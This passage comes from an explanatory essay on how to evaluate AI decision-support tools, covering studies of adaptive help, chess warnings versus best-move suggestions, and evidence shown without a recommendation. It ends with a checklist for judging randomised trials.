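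Improving learning was harder. In the second experiment, people who did not enjoy thinking hard learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often. A revised version of the paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), mentions only one technique known to help people learn from such tools, explanation without a recommendation, and only one earlier study supporting it. Software that chooses among kinds of help can't improve learning much if none of them teaches well.

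Nobody exercised in these experiments, so they did not test real outcomes, and participants answered the unassisted questions straight after practice. A trial described in AEI's *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* used a better measure, a real unassisted outcome in the form of a handwritten final exam without devices. Half the students got practice problems in a fixed order, and the other half got problems that software chose to suit their progress. The second half scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam. However, adapting the choice of problems is easier in a course than in a job search.

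#### Warnings instead of answers

An assistant can also point out that a decision is important and leave the user to make it. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, the AI showed the best move at critical moments. In other games it only warned that the moment was critical, and in others it gave no help.

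Players who were shown the best move did better on that move, but made more mistakes and took longer on later moves without help. Warnings improved the critical move by less, but later play also improved. A warning alone gave experts over 70% of the benefit of being shown the move, but gave weaker players less.

A trial that scored only the critical move would have favoured showing the answer over giving a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that showing the answer gains 10 points on the critical move but loses 2 on each of the next three, while a warning gains 7 points on the critical move and 1 on each of the next three. Over all four moves, showing the answer gains 4 points and the warning gains 10.

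Poulidis and colleagues think the answers made players put in less effort. One player quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Another possible explanation is that the best move leads to a position the player doesn't understand. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that the best move is only best if the player finds the best follow-up, which a human may not do. If so, the remedy is to suggest moves that the player can follow up. Researchers could separate the two explanations by starting other players in the same positions without showing them the move. If those players struggle just as much, the position is causing the difficulty.

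The experiment measured a real outcome, at least for chess, because it looked at whole games as well as single moves. It did not show whether players were better or worse in games weeks later. For the employment service, a warning might say that an advert asks for a licence the user hasn't listed, without suggesting another job. Weaker players gained less from warnings, so the service should check that people new to job searching can act on them.

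#### Evidence without a recommendation

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in the UK puzzles that asked whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group had no AI. Three groups saw an AI's recommendation, either alone or with extra material. A fifth group got no recommendation but could explore the AI's evidence. The AI was right 70% of the time.

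Benk and Miller looked at how much evidence people needed before they said yes, as well as how often they were right. Two people can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. Suppose 100 puzzles contain the theme and 100 don't:

| | Says yes when the theme is there | Says yes when it is not | Mistakes | Threshold *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious person | 60 | 20 | 60 | 0.29 |
| Ready to say yes | 80 | 40 | 60 | −0.29 |

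The threshold comes from the two rates of saying yes, *H* when the theme is there and *F* when it is not:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[Z(H) + Z(F)\right]$$

*Z* converts each rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A lower *c* means that the person needs less evidence.

All three kinds of recommendation lowered people's thresholds compared with having no AI. A recommendation alone lowered *c* by 0.19, while evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Benk and Miller conclude that evidence without a recommendation doesn't change people's thresholds. This is another case of treating "not significant" as "no change". If the groups were about the same size, the difference between 0.19 and 0.09 could be due to chance. Similar accuracy also doesn't show that the groups did equally well, because with about 58 people in each, the experiment could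 reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

A lower threshold is also not always worse. People without AI seem to have been very reluctant to say yes, so some of the shift may have corrected excessive caution. Saying yes too readily could lead a forensic analyst to accuse an innocent person, but it may only lead a job seeker to send one more application.

Decisions took 48.5 seconds on average with evidence alone and 28.9 with a recommendation alone. At that rate, ten vacancies would take over three minutes longer with evidence alone. The extra time could be worthwhile if people learned from it, but the experiment didn't take the AI away afterwards to check. It also used puzzles rather than measuring real outcomes. The service could run its own version by showing each vacancy's requirements beside the user's qualifications, without ranking the vacancies,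 and then giving everyone the withdrawal test. The same design would suit other changes, such as the restricted choices that Straitouri and colleagues tested in the wildfire game.

### Checking someone else's trial

News reports often leave out a study's less favorable results. The article on adaptive help from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) gives the accuracy gains in both experiments but doesn't mention that the gain in learning failed to replicate. A reader who has the paper can check the following points.

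| Check | Error it would catch |
|---|---|
| Did a lottery decide who had the tool? | Crediting the tool with the advantages of people who chose it |
| Is the main result something that happened to the user or the person served? | Taking clicks, acceptance or better notes for a benefit |
| Did one group never have the tool? | Mistaking "better than another version" for "better than nothing" |
| Does the analysis include everyone the lottery assigned? | Losing more weak participants from one group than from the other |
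| Did the researchers name the main outcome, margins and groups beforehand? | Picking the one good result out of twenty |
| If they claim no loss, does the whole interval lie above the margin? | Taking a small trial for a safe tool |
| Did former users work without the tool, and after a delay? | Taking good results during practice for lasting skill |
| If they say the tool helps one group more, did they compare the groups directly? | Treating one significant and one non-significant result as a difference |
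| Did the tool have only the information it would have in real use? | Expecting a gain that depended on knowing the right answers |
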